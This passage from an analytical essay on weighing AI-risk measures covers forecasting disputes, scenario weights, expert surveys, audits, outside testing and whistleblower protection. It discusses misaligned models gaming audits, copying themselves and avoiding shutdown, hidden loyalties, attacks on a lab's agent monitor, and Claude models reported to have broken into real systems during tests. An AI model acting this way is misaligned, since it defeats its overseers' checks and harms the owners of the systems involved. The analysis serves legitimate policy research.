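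Katzke cites the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament as a failure to converge. Its 169 participants estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. Hadshar reports median forecasts of 2.13% among the superforecasters and 12% among the domain experts.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group that had more time to consider each other's arguments. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes how 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts worked together for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, debated online and on video calls, and looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change somebody's mind. The concerned group's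 median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result. Both also put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at around 90%. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to less intelligent ones. One of the best cruxes they could settle by 2030 is whether evaluators will find that AI systems can copy themselves and avoid shutdown. Settling it would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

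This gap affects the weights unless the sceptics thought every scenario less likely by the same factor, and their reasons suggest they did not. The sceptics expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the concerned group expected this in 2045. The two groups were much closer on the chance of a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, with medians of 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. A sceptic with these views would probably give more weight to slow scenarios such as erosion and less to takeover. These results are not enough to determine the actual split, and the institute lists the question of which dangers each group had in mind as future research.

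Past accuracy does not settle who is right either. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the domain experts. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025; the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of that happening by then, and the domain experts 8.6%. But across all the questions with answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy barely correlated with their views on long-term risk. Someone can also be right about how fast AI will improve but wrong about what it will do with its abilities.

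Some of the disagreement comes from who is asked and how the question is put. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the domain experts had attended meetups of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major danger, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. When researchers asked the public about existential risk in two different ways, the median answer was 5% for one and 1 in 15 million for the other. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a broader sample of 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024 and did not ask for numerical estimates. Only 3% named existential risk as their biggest worry. Malicious use came first, at 10.6%.

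A researcher who worries most about fake news may still see a 5% chance of extinction, so a researcher's biggest worry can't be treated as a probability. But O'Donovan and colleagues object to surveys that ask for probabilities, because they think such surveys hide how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. Their criticism applies most strongly to an analyst who uses one panel's median as the weight, and less to one who keeps the spread of estimates.

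There are two practical ways to keep it. One is to replace each probability with a range and work out the weights at both ends. If the running example's probability of takeover could be anything from 3% to 18%, a sixfold range about as wide as the gap in the 2022 tournament, the weights become:

| Probability of takeover | Takeover | Misuse | Erosion | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
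| 8% (running example) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 18% | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

All four weights change even though only one probability did, because the weights must sum to one. An analyst should therefore put ranges on the probabilities and losses, then calculate the weights from them. Choosing each weight separately from a range would produce sets of weights that don't sum to one.

The other way is to collect several complete sets of weights, each from a person or group with a consistent view, and keep them separate. A median is still a sensible main set, since the median forecasts in the 2022 tournament were much more accurate than the typical individual's. The other sets can then show whether the ranking depends on whom the analyst believes.

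### How bad each scenario would be

The second input depends on values as well as facts, so better forecasting cannot settle it. For example, two people might agree that an engineered pandemic would kill half of humanity and that the survivors would rebuild within a century. Someone who counts only people alive today would call this half as bad as extinction, while someone who also counts all future generations would call it much less than half as bad, because nearly all of those generations would still be born.

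Badness therefore needs its own column, often filled in by different people from those who estimate probability. A foundation can take its probabilities from forecasters, but its trustees have to decide which losses matter most to them. Questions about "concern" or "worry" are a poor substitute for separate estimates, because the answers mix probability and badness in unknown proportions. Multiplying those answers by another estimate of badness would count part of the badness twice.

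The comparison between lock-in and takeover is especially contested. Some people who want more work on preventing AI-enabled coups are willing to assume that rule by a few humans would be only a tenth as bad as rule by AI systems. A plausible reason for this low figure is that even a selfish ruler would probably value some things most people value, such as friendship and pleasure, so the future would keep part of its worth.

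Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, tentatively takes the opposite view. Davidson argues that evolution often rewarded humans for selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers try to reward AI systems only for good behaviour and can monitor them far more closely than any society monitors its members. AI models at the time were already more patient, honest and selfless than people. A human ruler might also be vengeful or sadistic, which seems less likely for an AI, and might make disastrous mistakes that a very capable system would avoid.

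The comparison between human and AI takeover depends mainly on what kind of human and what kind of AI would seize power, and both are probably worse than average. A would-be dictator is more likely than most people to be narcissistic, manipulative and callous. An AI that seized power would have escaped its developers' control, which suggests that their training had failed. Davidson replies that the training might have failed only partly, giving the AI decent values but not making it accept human control.

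This reply could be right, but it is hard to rely on. The same training produces both the values and the obedience, so, as Davidson accepts, a failure in one is some evidence of a failure in the other. Davidson also concedes that future systems may learn mostly from automated tasks that reward success, with less training in kindness, and might then use the future for something of almost no value to humans. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalls that several people had considered the question earlier and concluded that human takeover was probably better than AI takeover.

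With opinions this far apart, a range is more honest than a single figure. Changing only the relative loss from lock-in in the running example gives:

| Relative loss from lock-in | Weight of lock-in | Weight of takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (a tenth as bad as takeover) | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 (running example) | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| 1 (equally bad) | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| 1.5 (half as bad again) | 0.35 | 0.31 |

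Lock-in gets the largest weight once its relative loss exceeds 0.08 ÷ 0.06 = 1.33. An analyst who doesn't estimate how bad it would be to live under a permanent dictator therefore leaves out one of the most influential numbers in the table.

### Where effort changes most

Some planners concentrate on the futures in which their work would make the most difference, even if other futures are likelier or more dangerous. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, does this for takeover. The plans, of which there are five despite the title, depend on how much political will there is to prevent it:

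| Plan | What the political will allows |
|---|---|
| **A** | Strong international cooperation gives about ten years for safety work and a slow, controlled increase in AI capability |
| **B** | The US government secures one to three years of lead time for safety work |
| **C** | The leading AI company spends its lead of two to nine months on the problem |
| **D** | A small team inside a company works with limited computing power and little support from the institution |
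| **E** | Almost nobody makes a dedicated effort |

In the previous section's terms, all five plans are political settings and belong to the takeover column. Greenblatt puts the risk of takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, but advises people to work mainly on Plans C and D. This advice gives AI companies' staff and leaders a central role.

A few extra people or ideas could plausibly change the outcome in the scenarios between Plan A and Plan E. Under Plan A, a great deal of safety work would happen anyway. Plan E has the highest risk, but hardly anyone would be there to use a new safety technique, so the useful task there is to build political will.

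Suppose, as an invented example, that two settings are equally likely. Takeover risk is 70% in the first, where a measure would lower it by one percentage point, and 30% in the second, where the measure would lower it by five. On average, the measure lowers the risk by 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3 points, and 2.5 of those come from the second, safer setting. A planner with this measure is therefore right to prepare mainly for that setting.

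All of this belongs in the effects. The average risk of takeover over the two settings is 50%, and the measure removes 3 of those 50 percentage points, so its effect in the takeover column is 6%. The weight of takeover depends on the 50% risk and on how bad takeover would be, not on the planner's influence.

An analyst who raises the weights of scenarios that seem easy to influence counts the same advantage twice. Take two new measures, with the running example's weights. The first removes 4% of the loss from takeover and nothing else, so its expected value is 0.40 × 4% = 1.6%. The second removes 6% of the loss from misuse and nothing else, so its expected value is 0.20 × 6% = 1.2%. Now suppose the analyst multiplies the weight of misuse by 1.5 because it seems one and a half times as easy to reduce, although the 6% already reflects that. After rescaling, takeover has a weight of 0.36 and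 misuse 0.27. The expected values become about 1.5% and 1.6%, so the worse measure ranks higher.

The same applies to neglect. People who favour work against coups often argue that each extra researcher would achieve a lot because so few people do this work. If they are right, measures against coups should get larger effects in the lock-in column, even if a coup would be only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover. If a funder can do nothing about a scenario, the scenario keeps its full weight and the funder enters zeros in that column.

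## Estimating what a measure does in each scenario

Each effect in the robustness table is the share of a scenario's expected loss that the fixed budget removes, beyond what would happen anyway. For example, if the leading AI companies are already about to hire independent auditors, a charity that campaigns for audits removes very little risk, however well the audits work.

A measure's effect also depends on the budget, because some measures achieve almost nothing until spending passes a threshold. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked 53 experts to rate areas of technical research, assuming about 10 million dollars in extra funding over two years. Eight areas came out as very important but too difficult to advance with that funding, including the security of AI supply chains and methods for eliciting a model's knowledge. A funder with 10 million dollars should enter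 small effects for such work, while a government with a billion might enter large ones.

### Three factors

Few people can guess an effect directly with any confidence. It is easier to estimate three simpler numbers and multiply them:

effect = added chance of adoption × coverage × efficacy

The added chance of adoption is how much the money raises the probability that somebody puts the measure into practice. If a campaign raises the chance of an audit law from 30% to 50%, this factor is 0.2. For a research project, it is the added chance that the work produces a usable method and developers then use it.

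Coverage is the share of the scenario's expected loss that comes from pathways the measure can affect. A pathway is one way for the scenario to come about, such as an engineered virus or a cyberattack in the case of misuse. Because coverage depends on losses rather than the number of pathways, a measure that affects nine pathways out of ten has a coverage of only 0.2 if the tenth accounts for 80% of the loss.

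Efficacy is the share of the loss on those pathways that the measure removes once it is in place, allowing for the usual mistakes and evasion. It is negative if the measure increases the loss. If a measure reduces the loss on some pathways and increases it on others in the same scenario, the analyst should estimate the two effects separately and add them.

### The row for independent audits

One measure in the running example is independent audits with incident reporting. Outside experts examine the most capable AI models before release, and developers have to report serious failures to a public body. The three factors give this row:

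| Scenario | Added chance of adoption | Coverage | Efficacy | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Takeover** | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 4% |
| **Misuse** | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 4% |
| **Erosion** | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2% |
| **Lock-in** | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 4% |

The added chance of adoption is the same in all four scenarios because a single law would apply to all of them. It may depend heavily on events. When the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) surveyed 350 experts, more than 70% said a serious AI accident was the most likely trigger for change, and only 5% expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep pace with AI. An analyst could account for this by estimating the added chance with and without an accident. If there is a 50% chance of an accident, and the campaign adds 35 percentage points to the chance of a law if one happens, because a draft is ready, but only 5 points if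 it doesn't, the average is 0.5 × 35 + 0.5 × 5 = 20 percentage points.

For a federal law in the United States, 0.2 would be a generous estimate. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, a Delphi study from March 2026, concludes that comprehensive federal action is unlikely in the near term and that progress may depend on individual states and voluntary measures. The experts considered 11 categories of law and policy, and they ended the study more sceptical that most of them were feasible.

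The other two factors differ between scenarios. In takeover, coverage is 0.5 because auditors can only examine the models they know about, and half the loss comes from secret projects and from developers in countries without such a law. Efficacy is 0.4 because a misaligned model might recognise the audit and behave well until it is over. In misuse, auditors can try the same tricks as attackers and see whether the safeguards hold, but attackers can also download a model and remove its safeguards.

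Coverage is lowest in the erosion scenario because most of the loss there comes from AI systems that do what their owners want. Auditors would find no fault in them, and developers would have no incident to report. In the lock-in scenario, an audit might uncover a loyalty that someone hid in a model during training, but it would hardly restrain a government that controls both the AI and the auditors.

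All of these numbers are invented. But a critic can point to the one they think is wrong, which they couldn't do with a bare "4%". Someone who thinks auditors could examine only a quarter of the danger in the takeover scenario would halve the coverage, and the effect would fall to 2%.

### What expert surveys can contribute

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a real robustness table. It reports a survey of 76 experts on 27 measures and four risks: disruption of critical infrastructure, damage to democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction, and discrimination. The three measures that stood out were incident reporting with security information sharing, independent audits before release, and risk assessments before release. More than 60% of the experts agreed that each would be effective against each of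 the four risks, and more than 40% included each in their preferred combination of measures.

Two of the three make up the audit row, so the survey supports the idea that audits and incident reporting help against several kinds of harm. It does not support any particular number in the row, because agreement that a measure works is not an estimate of how well it works. If all the experts think one measure removes 1% of a risk, agreement is 100% and the average estimate is 1%. If half think another measure removes 60% and half think it does nothing, agreement is 50% but the average estimate is 30%.

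Uuk and colleagues also told respondents to assume good implementation. That leaves out adoption altogether and makes efficacy look better than it would be in practice, and the researchers acknowledge that the ratings are probably too high. (How to correct for overestimates comes later, because the correction can change which measure wins.)

The four risks don't match the four scenarios either. Weapons of mass destruction belong under misuse, and damage to democracy could be part of erosion or lock-in. Discrimination has no column, and none of the four risks corresponds to takeover. The experts' comments are still useful. For example, some experts commented that audits are less suited to diffuse, long-term risks, which is a reason to give audits a low figure under erosion.

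*New Survey* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), asked 51 experts whether companies that aim to build AGI should adopt each of 50 practices. On average, 85.2% of the experts agreed with a practice, and only 4.5% of all ratings were disagreements. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average practice scored 1.39, independent audits scored 1.8, and even the least popular practice scored above zero. A funder can't use these results to rank the 50 practices, because nearly all of them are good ideas and the experts did not have to choose between them.

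#### Disagreement about whether a goal is good

People in AI governance also disagree about whether some goals would do more good than harm. For its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, the think tank Rethink Priorities wrote to 229 people with knowledge of the field in October and November 2022 and received 107 responses. The survey asked respondents how they would feel about funding for each of 53 "intermediate goals", which are more specific than "reduce the risk of AI accidents" but less specific than a single project.

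A question about funding is better for filling in a table than one about whether companies should adopt a practice. It is closer to the decision a funder faces, and it gives respondents who think a goal is harmful an obvious way to say so. The answers for individual goals are less widely known than they might be. MichaelA and MaxRa (2023), who ran the survey, explain in the discussion below their announcement that the results are in a shared folder and that readers must follow a policy on sharing them.

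Averaging hides disagreement about whether a measure helps or harms. If half of a panel thinks a measure removes 6% of the loss in a scenario and the other half thinks it adds 6%, the average is zero, the same as for a measure that everyone thinks has no effect. An analyst who finds such a split should keep both figures and ask what each group is assuming.

The groups often have different plans in mind. Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, in *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, argue that which policy goals people choose depends greatly on how they think the world could get through the arrival of powerful AI. For example, someone who hopes that one responsible country will stay ahead might welcome faster data centre construction there, while someone who hopes for an international halt would consider it harmful. There is a mild case in the GovAI survey, where the practice that met the most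 disagreement, at 16.2%, was that companies should not release models much more capable than any existing ones.

Both surveys are now mainly of historical interest. One of the organisers commented under *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* that it took place before ChatGPT's release opened up new possibilities for policy, so its list of goals may have odd omissions.

#### Newer surveys

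Later surveys have improved on the older ones in some respects, but most still measure agreement. In the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), experts rated their agreement with 98 statements about the thresholds at which an AI system should face extra scrutiny or a developer should pause. The results could help a government design a measure, but they are little help in estimating how much risk it would remove.

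O'Brien and colleagues came closer to what a funder needs by specifying a budget of 10 million dollars. Experts rated each research area's importance (whether solving its problems would significantly reduce severe harm) and tractability (whether that budget would bring significant progress). Importance is roughly coverage times efficacy, and tractability is related to the added chance of adoption. But the survey treated severe harm as one category, so its ratings would fill a single column at best.

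Experts in the RAND study rated approaches for desirability and feasibility, and were generally not very optimistic. According to ThinkTankWeekly's 2026 summary, they found voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks most promising. This modestly supports the incident-reporting half of the audit row.

### From forecasts to a cell

Forecasts of how a measure would change a risk are more useful than ratings, because they can supply one of the three factors. The best example concerns biological weapons, for which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* collected forecasts from 46 experts and 22 top generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert's forecasts were:

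| Situation | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the package of safeguards, AI companies would keep their most capable models closed and protect them against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its rules. Companies that sell synthetic DNA would also have to screen their customers and orders.

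The package removes 0.85 of the 1.25 percentage points, or 68% of the risk. But AI adds only 0.95 of those points, and the rest don't belong in the misuse column. If the whole reduction fell on the points that AI adds, the package would remove 89% of the AI-related risk, so its efficacy is probably somewhere between 68% and 89%.

These figures can't go directly into the table because they assume that companies and governments adopt the package. Suppose a funder could raise the chance of adoption by 10 percentage points, engineered epidemics make up half of the expected loss from misuse, and efficacy is 0.7. The effect in the misuse column is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 3.5%, about a twentieth of the headline figure. Even this assumes that the safeguards work as well against the worst epidemics as against those that kill just over 100,000 people.

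GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* builds its estimate from parts, using past attacks, expert opinion and the frequency of comparable events. Suppose AI gave an extra 10% of people with a science or engineering degree the ability to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. The report concludes that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, equivalent to 12,000 extra expected deaths per year. A model like this helps the analyst see which step towards an attack a measure would act on, and it includes the size of the loss as well as its probability.

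Risk need not change in proportion to any one link. The Forecasting Research Institute later studied forecasts of a randomised trial that tested whether access to AI improves people's laboratory skills. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be only twice as high if a future trial showed a fivefold improvement. A measure that sharply reduces the help people get from AI may therefore reduce the risk much less.

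In the same work, superforecasters predicted the trial's results more accurately than experts in biosecurity or virology did. One trial on one subject doesn't justify ignoring experts, who are better placed to list the pathways, but the analyst should consult some people who are good at estimating for the final numbers.

### Choosing a scale

Percentages take the most work, and many analysts will be tempted to use something simpler. Whether they can depends on what they want to do with the table:

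| Scale | What it allows | What it doesn't allow |
|---|---|---|
| **Plus and minus signs** | Counting the scenarios in which a measure helps, and finding sign reversals | Weighing one large gain against several small ones |
| **Scores from one to five** | Putting measures in order within a scenario | Recording harm, or adding and multiplying scores, unless each score has a known size |
| **Percentages** | Calculating expected values and break-even weights | Telling a careful estimate from a wild guess, unless each percentage has a range |

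Plus and minus signs are a good way to start because they take minutes to fill in and immediately show which measures might do harm. But the audit row would have four identical plus signs, which would hide that audits are weaker in the erosion scenario.

The steps between scores from one to five may be of very different sizes, even though such scores look more precise. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied average importance by average tractability to get a "promise" score of up to 25. Suppose one research area scores 5 and 3, for a total of 15, and another scores 4 and 4, for a total of 16. The second ranks higher, but if 3 stands for 10%, 4 for 20% and 5 for 60%, the first is worth 0.6 × 0.1 = 6% and the second 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%.

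Small numbers of raters add to the problem. The survey's top-ranked area, on how abilities emerge as AI models grow, scored 21.25 based on three ratings for importance and four for tractability. If one rater had given it a 4 for importance instead of a 5, it would have dropped to third place. O'Brien and colleagues advise readers to treat the results as directional.

A five-point scale can also hide differences. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, pragmatic efforts lowered the average severity of every risk by a similar amount, between 0.36 and 0.53 points, but the chance of catastrophe fell by a much larger proportion for competitive dynamics than for power centralisation.

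The same study shows why an effect should be expressed as a percentage of the loss, not in percentage points. The largest falls in points were among the risks with the highest starting values, and Saeri and colleagues cannot tell whether those risks are easier to reduce or had further to fall. Dividing each fall by its starting value removes the second possibility, at least arithmetically.

Percentages look more exact than they are. For audits in the takeover scenario, suppose that the added chance of adoption could be anything from 0.1 to 0.3, coverage from 0.3 to 0.7 and efficacy from 0.2 to 0.6. The effect could then range from 0.6% to 12.6%. The three factors are unlikely to all be at the same extreme, but a single figure of 4% doesn't show how wide the range is.

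A reasonable compromise is to let experts give scores after telling them what each score means. For example, 1 could mean an effect of 1%, with each further point doubling it, so that 5 means 16%. Experts can then answer quickly, and the analyst can convert the scores into percentages before adding them up. The scale also needs a zero for measures that have no effect and negative scores for measures that do harm.

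### Common errors

The easiest mistake is to score a measure by its purpose instead of its probable effect. Audits are meant to catch dangerous models, so an analyst might enter 40% for takeover, which is the efficacy alone and ten times the effect. This error would also distort the ranking, because accounting for adoption lowers the score of a treaty between rivals much more than that of a measure a company could adopt tomorrow.

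A subtler form of the mistake is to combine the best features of two versions of a measure. Suppose a strict audit law has an added chance of adoption of 0.1 and an efficacy of 0.6 against takeover, while a weak one has 0.4 and 0.1. With a coverage of 0.5, the strict law removes 3% of the loss and the weak one 2%. An analyst who uses the weak law's chance of adoption and the strict law's efficacy would estimate a reduction of 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 12%. To prevent this, each row should describe one version of the measure in enough detail that analysts estimate every factor for that version.

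Another error is the halo effect, in which a good impression of a measure in one scenario raises its scores in all the others. If the analyst used the takeover coverage of 0.5 for erosion too, the audit row would show 5% there instead of 2%. Halo effects are hard for outsiders to detect. Respondents to the survey by Uuk and colleagues rated the leading measures highly against all four risks, which could mean that the measures are broadly useful or that respondents liked them.

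The best protection is to fill in the table one column at a time. For each column, the analyst lists the pathways to that scenario, then identifies which ones each measure would affect. Different people can fill in different columns so that nobody sees how a measure scored in other scenarios. People do make distinctions when asked to. ThinkTankWeekly reports that in the RAND study, the average effectiveness score was 3.3 for influencing AI developers but only 2.3 for influencing malicious users.

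The third common error comes from blank cells, which a spreadsheet treats as zeros. Analysts who rely on published lists of measures are likely to have blanks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) collected 831 measures from 13 documents and found that many did not specify which type of risk they addressed. How often such documents mention a measure also doesn't show how important it is. They rarely mentioned work on aligning AI systems with human goals, although the initiative considers it fundamental to preventing catastrophe.

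A blank cell usually means that nobody has looked for an effect. If the erosion cell in the audit row were blank, the spreadsheet would count it as zero and lower the expected value of audits by 0.25 × 2% = 0.5 percentage points. If the true effect were negative, the harm would be left out. Averages can also leave out missing estimates. In the GovAI survey, 26% of respondents answered "I don't know" about enterprise risk management, a standard method for managing all of a company's risks together. The researchers excluded these answers from the average, so a reader who sees only the average can't tell that about a quarter of the experts had no opinion.

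The analyst should enter a zero only after considering the pathways and finding none that the measure affects. Otherwise, a wide range such as −2% to 4% is better than a blank. If no number would be credible, the analyst should enter a question mark.

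## Measures that help in most of the scenarios

Once the table has estimates, the analyst can pick out the measures that help in most of the scenarios, meaning at least three of the four. This step needs only the direction of each effect, marked with a plus for a probable gain, a minus for probable harm, a zero if the measure affects none of the main pathways, or a question mark if the gains and harm are too close to tell which is larger.

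Each plus needs its own reason, because a row of pluses may otherwise reflect only a halo effect. It also helps to check whether the reasons share an assumption. If a measure works in all four scenarios only if governments act on warnings, being wrong about governments would cancel all four pluses.

### Todd's eleven priorities

In 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd published a list of priorities that came out of a similar search. Todd wanted to avoid plans that depend on winning a contested argument, such as whether to halt AI development or race China. Todd therefore looked for interventions that help, or are at least roughly neutral, according to many views of AI risk, and then asked which of them are most neglected relative to their upside, especially in the most dangerous scenarios. The result has eleven entries:

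1. Speed up research on aligning and controlling AI before AI starts to speed up its own development.
2. Make it clear what AI can already do, through outside testing and tracking of computing power.
3. Agree on red lines and plan emergency responses, including an off switch.
4. Work out now how an international slowdown would operate, so that it is ready when the political will arrives.
5. Maintain a balance of power among companies and countries, and work towards a treaty that shares the benefits of AI.
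6. Secure AI companies so that nobody can easily steal their best models.
7. Eliminate the worst risks from engineered pandemics.
8. Prepare for questions that come after AGI, such as how to treat digital minds and govern space.
9. Prepare to use AI itself on all of these problems.
10. Alert the public and train more people for this work.
11. Improve the list.

Todd's rule tests measures against people's views rather than against scenarios. Someone who wants to halt AI and someone who wants to win the race can both support better air filters in public buildings, but the filters would be no use against a coup. The later part of the rule can also favour a measure that helps in only one scenario, if the measure is neglected and the scenario is dangerous enough.

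The list covers erosion only briefly. The three risks Todd emphasises are loss of control, concentration of power and engineered pandemics, which roughly match takeover, lock-in and part of misuse. Gradual disempowerment appears only under the eighth priority, among the questions that remain if humanity gets through the rest. Todd also looked for agreement among the people Todd most respects, so a different group might have produced a different list. Todd accepts that any entry could make things worse.

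Most of the entries are too broad to be rows in a robustness table, but they contain six measures that an analyst can assess in each scenario: outside testing, whistleblower protection, security of model weights, audits for hidden loyalties, AI tools for reasoning, and resilience to pandemics and cyberattacks.

### Outside testing with transparency

Outside testers examine a company's most capable models, including those it uses only internally, and publish what the models can do. In the takeover scenario, testers may find that a model can act covertly, or that the company's monitoring would miss such behavior. In the misuse scenario, they may find that safeguards are weak or missing.

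In the lock-in scenario, testing lets other people know who is ahead. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, is the most detailed work on preventing an AI-assisted power grab. It argues that others can step in only if they know that a company has powerful capabilities in areas such as cyberattacks or military research. Forethought also wants companies to disclose who uses their systems, for what purpose and with how much computing power. Beth Barnes, who founded the testing organisation METR, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the gap between the models companies have internally and those that outsiders have properly overseen should not become arbitrarily large.

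Published results help least in the erosion scenario. They give unions and finance ministries some warning of which jobs AI can do, but the pressure to automate remains.

Preparing for outside scrutiny can reveal problems that internal checks missed. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff gathering material to share with METR later found a fourth break-in in a set of transcripts that this search had missed. Anthropic then scanned some 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

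A duty to publish can have the same effect for misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report disclosing an eleven-month gap, from May 2025 to April 2026, in the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons.

Testers also find faults that companies can fix. METR lists a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

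#### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work on Anthropic's August risk report illustrates what outside scrutiny can and can't establish. Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models as low, up from very low in February. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument for that rating on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* and published their conclusions on October 20.

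Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

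Jurkovic and colleagues could not establish whether the models had hidden misaligned goals. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any passage, but it made no redactions. For someone filling in the table, the reason for the low risk matters most. If safety depends on limited capability, the conclusion will become outdated as the models improve, so a funder should budget for repeated reviews.

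Another METR team had much more access, but could publish less of what it saw. It studied internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's main estimate, that the models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR also judged that the public version of the risk report understated the acceleration. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

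Outsiders can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the team found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing the details could show other developers how to go faster. That is a fair reason, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

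Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that this trust is misplaced because METR has too few staff and too many personal ties to Anthropic, and because Anthropic could take away any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. But it accepts no payment from the companies it evaluates, and it published unwelcome findings just before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public.

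A month after Gyges wrote, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of the METR staff's risk analysis. This answers part of Gyges's criticism, but not the point about authority, since METR still cannot make Anthropic do anything. An analyst who agrees with Gyges should lower their estimate of voluntary testing's efficacy and keep the plus signs.

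### Whistleblower protection

Whistleblower protection can help expose problems that a company does not show to testers. Forethought recommends secure reporting channels and protection from retaliation as a failsafe when other kinds of transparency fail. An employee might report that managers ignored signs of misalignment, that a filter against weapons advice is off, or that the chief executive has demanded a private version of the model without safeguards. These examples would justify a plus in the takeover, misuse and lock-in columns, respectively.

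Erosion gets the lowest score, zero, because firms don't have to hide that they are replacing people with AI, and many will announce it to their shareholders.

The recent evidence consists of individual cases. In October 2026 David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and publicly criticised AI companies for working carelessly. He wanted a change of culture more than any particular law. Zvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* describes him as one of a growing group of employees who have quit in protest, and mentions that OpenAI fired three safety researchers in the same week.

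Cases like Robinson's show that employees know things the public would want to hear. They are weaker evidence that protection would add much, because these employees spoke without it. The added benefit comes from people who would otherwise keep quiet, and we can't tell from resignations how many there are. A funder could learn more from an anonymous survey asking current employees what they would report and to whom.

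Whistleblower protection will also become less useful against lock-in as companies automate their own work. Forethought warns that AI systems could develop weapons without any human workers who might report it. One proposed remedy is to configure AI systems to alert independent bodies when someone asks for help with a coup. A system secretly loyal to the plotters would presumably not report them, so this remedy depends on audits for hidden loyalties.

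### Security of model weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, not the weights assigned to the scenarios. Anyone with a copy can run the model and remove its safeguards. Keeping the weights secure therefore directly reduces misuse by denying criminals a copy without safeguards. The effect is partly a delay, because attackers can wait until someone releases a comparable model for anyone to download.

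In the takeover scenario, the same security measures make it harder for a model to copy itself to servers outside the company. Todd adds that poor security would make it easier for AI agents to hack other AI companies, and that theft would spread dangerous capabilities before society could adapt. Todd doubts that companies can currently keep out a determined national adversary, but thinks better security would still leave fewer groups able to steal a model and make the theft take longer.

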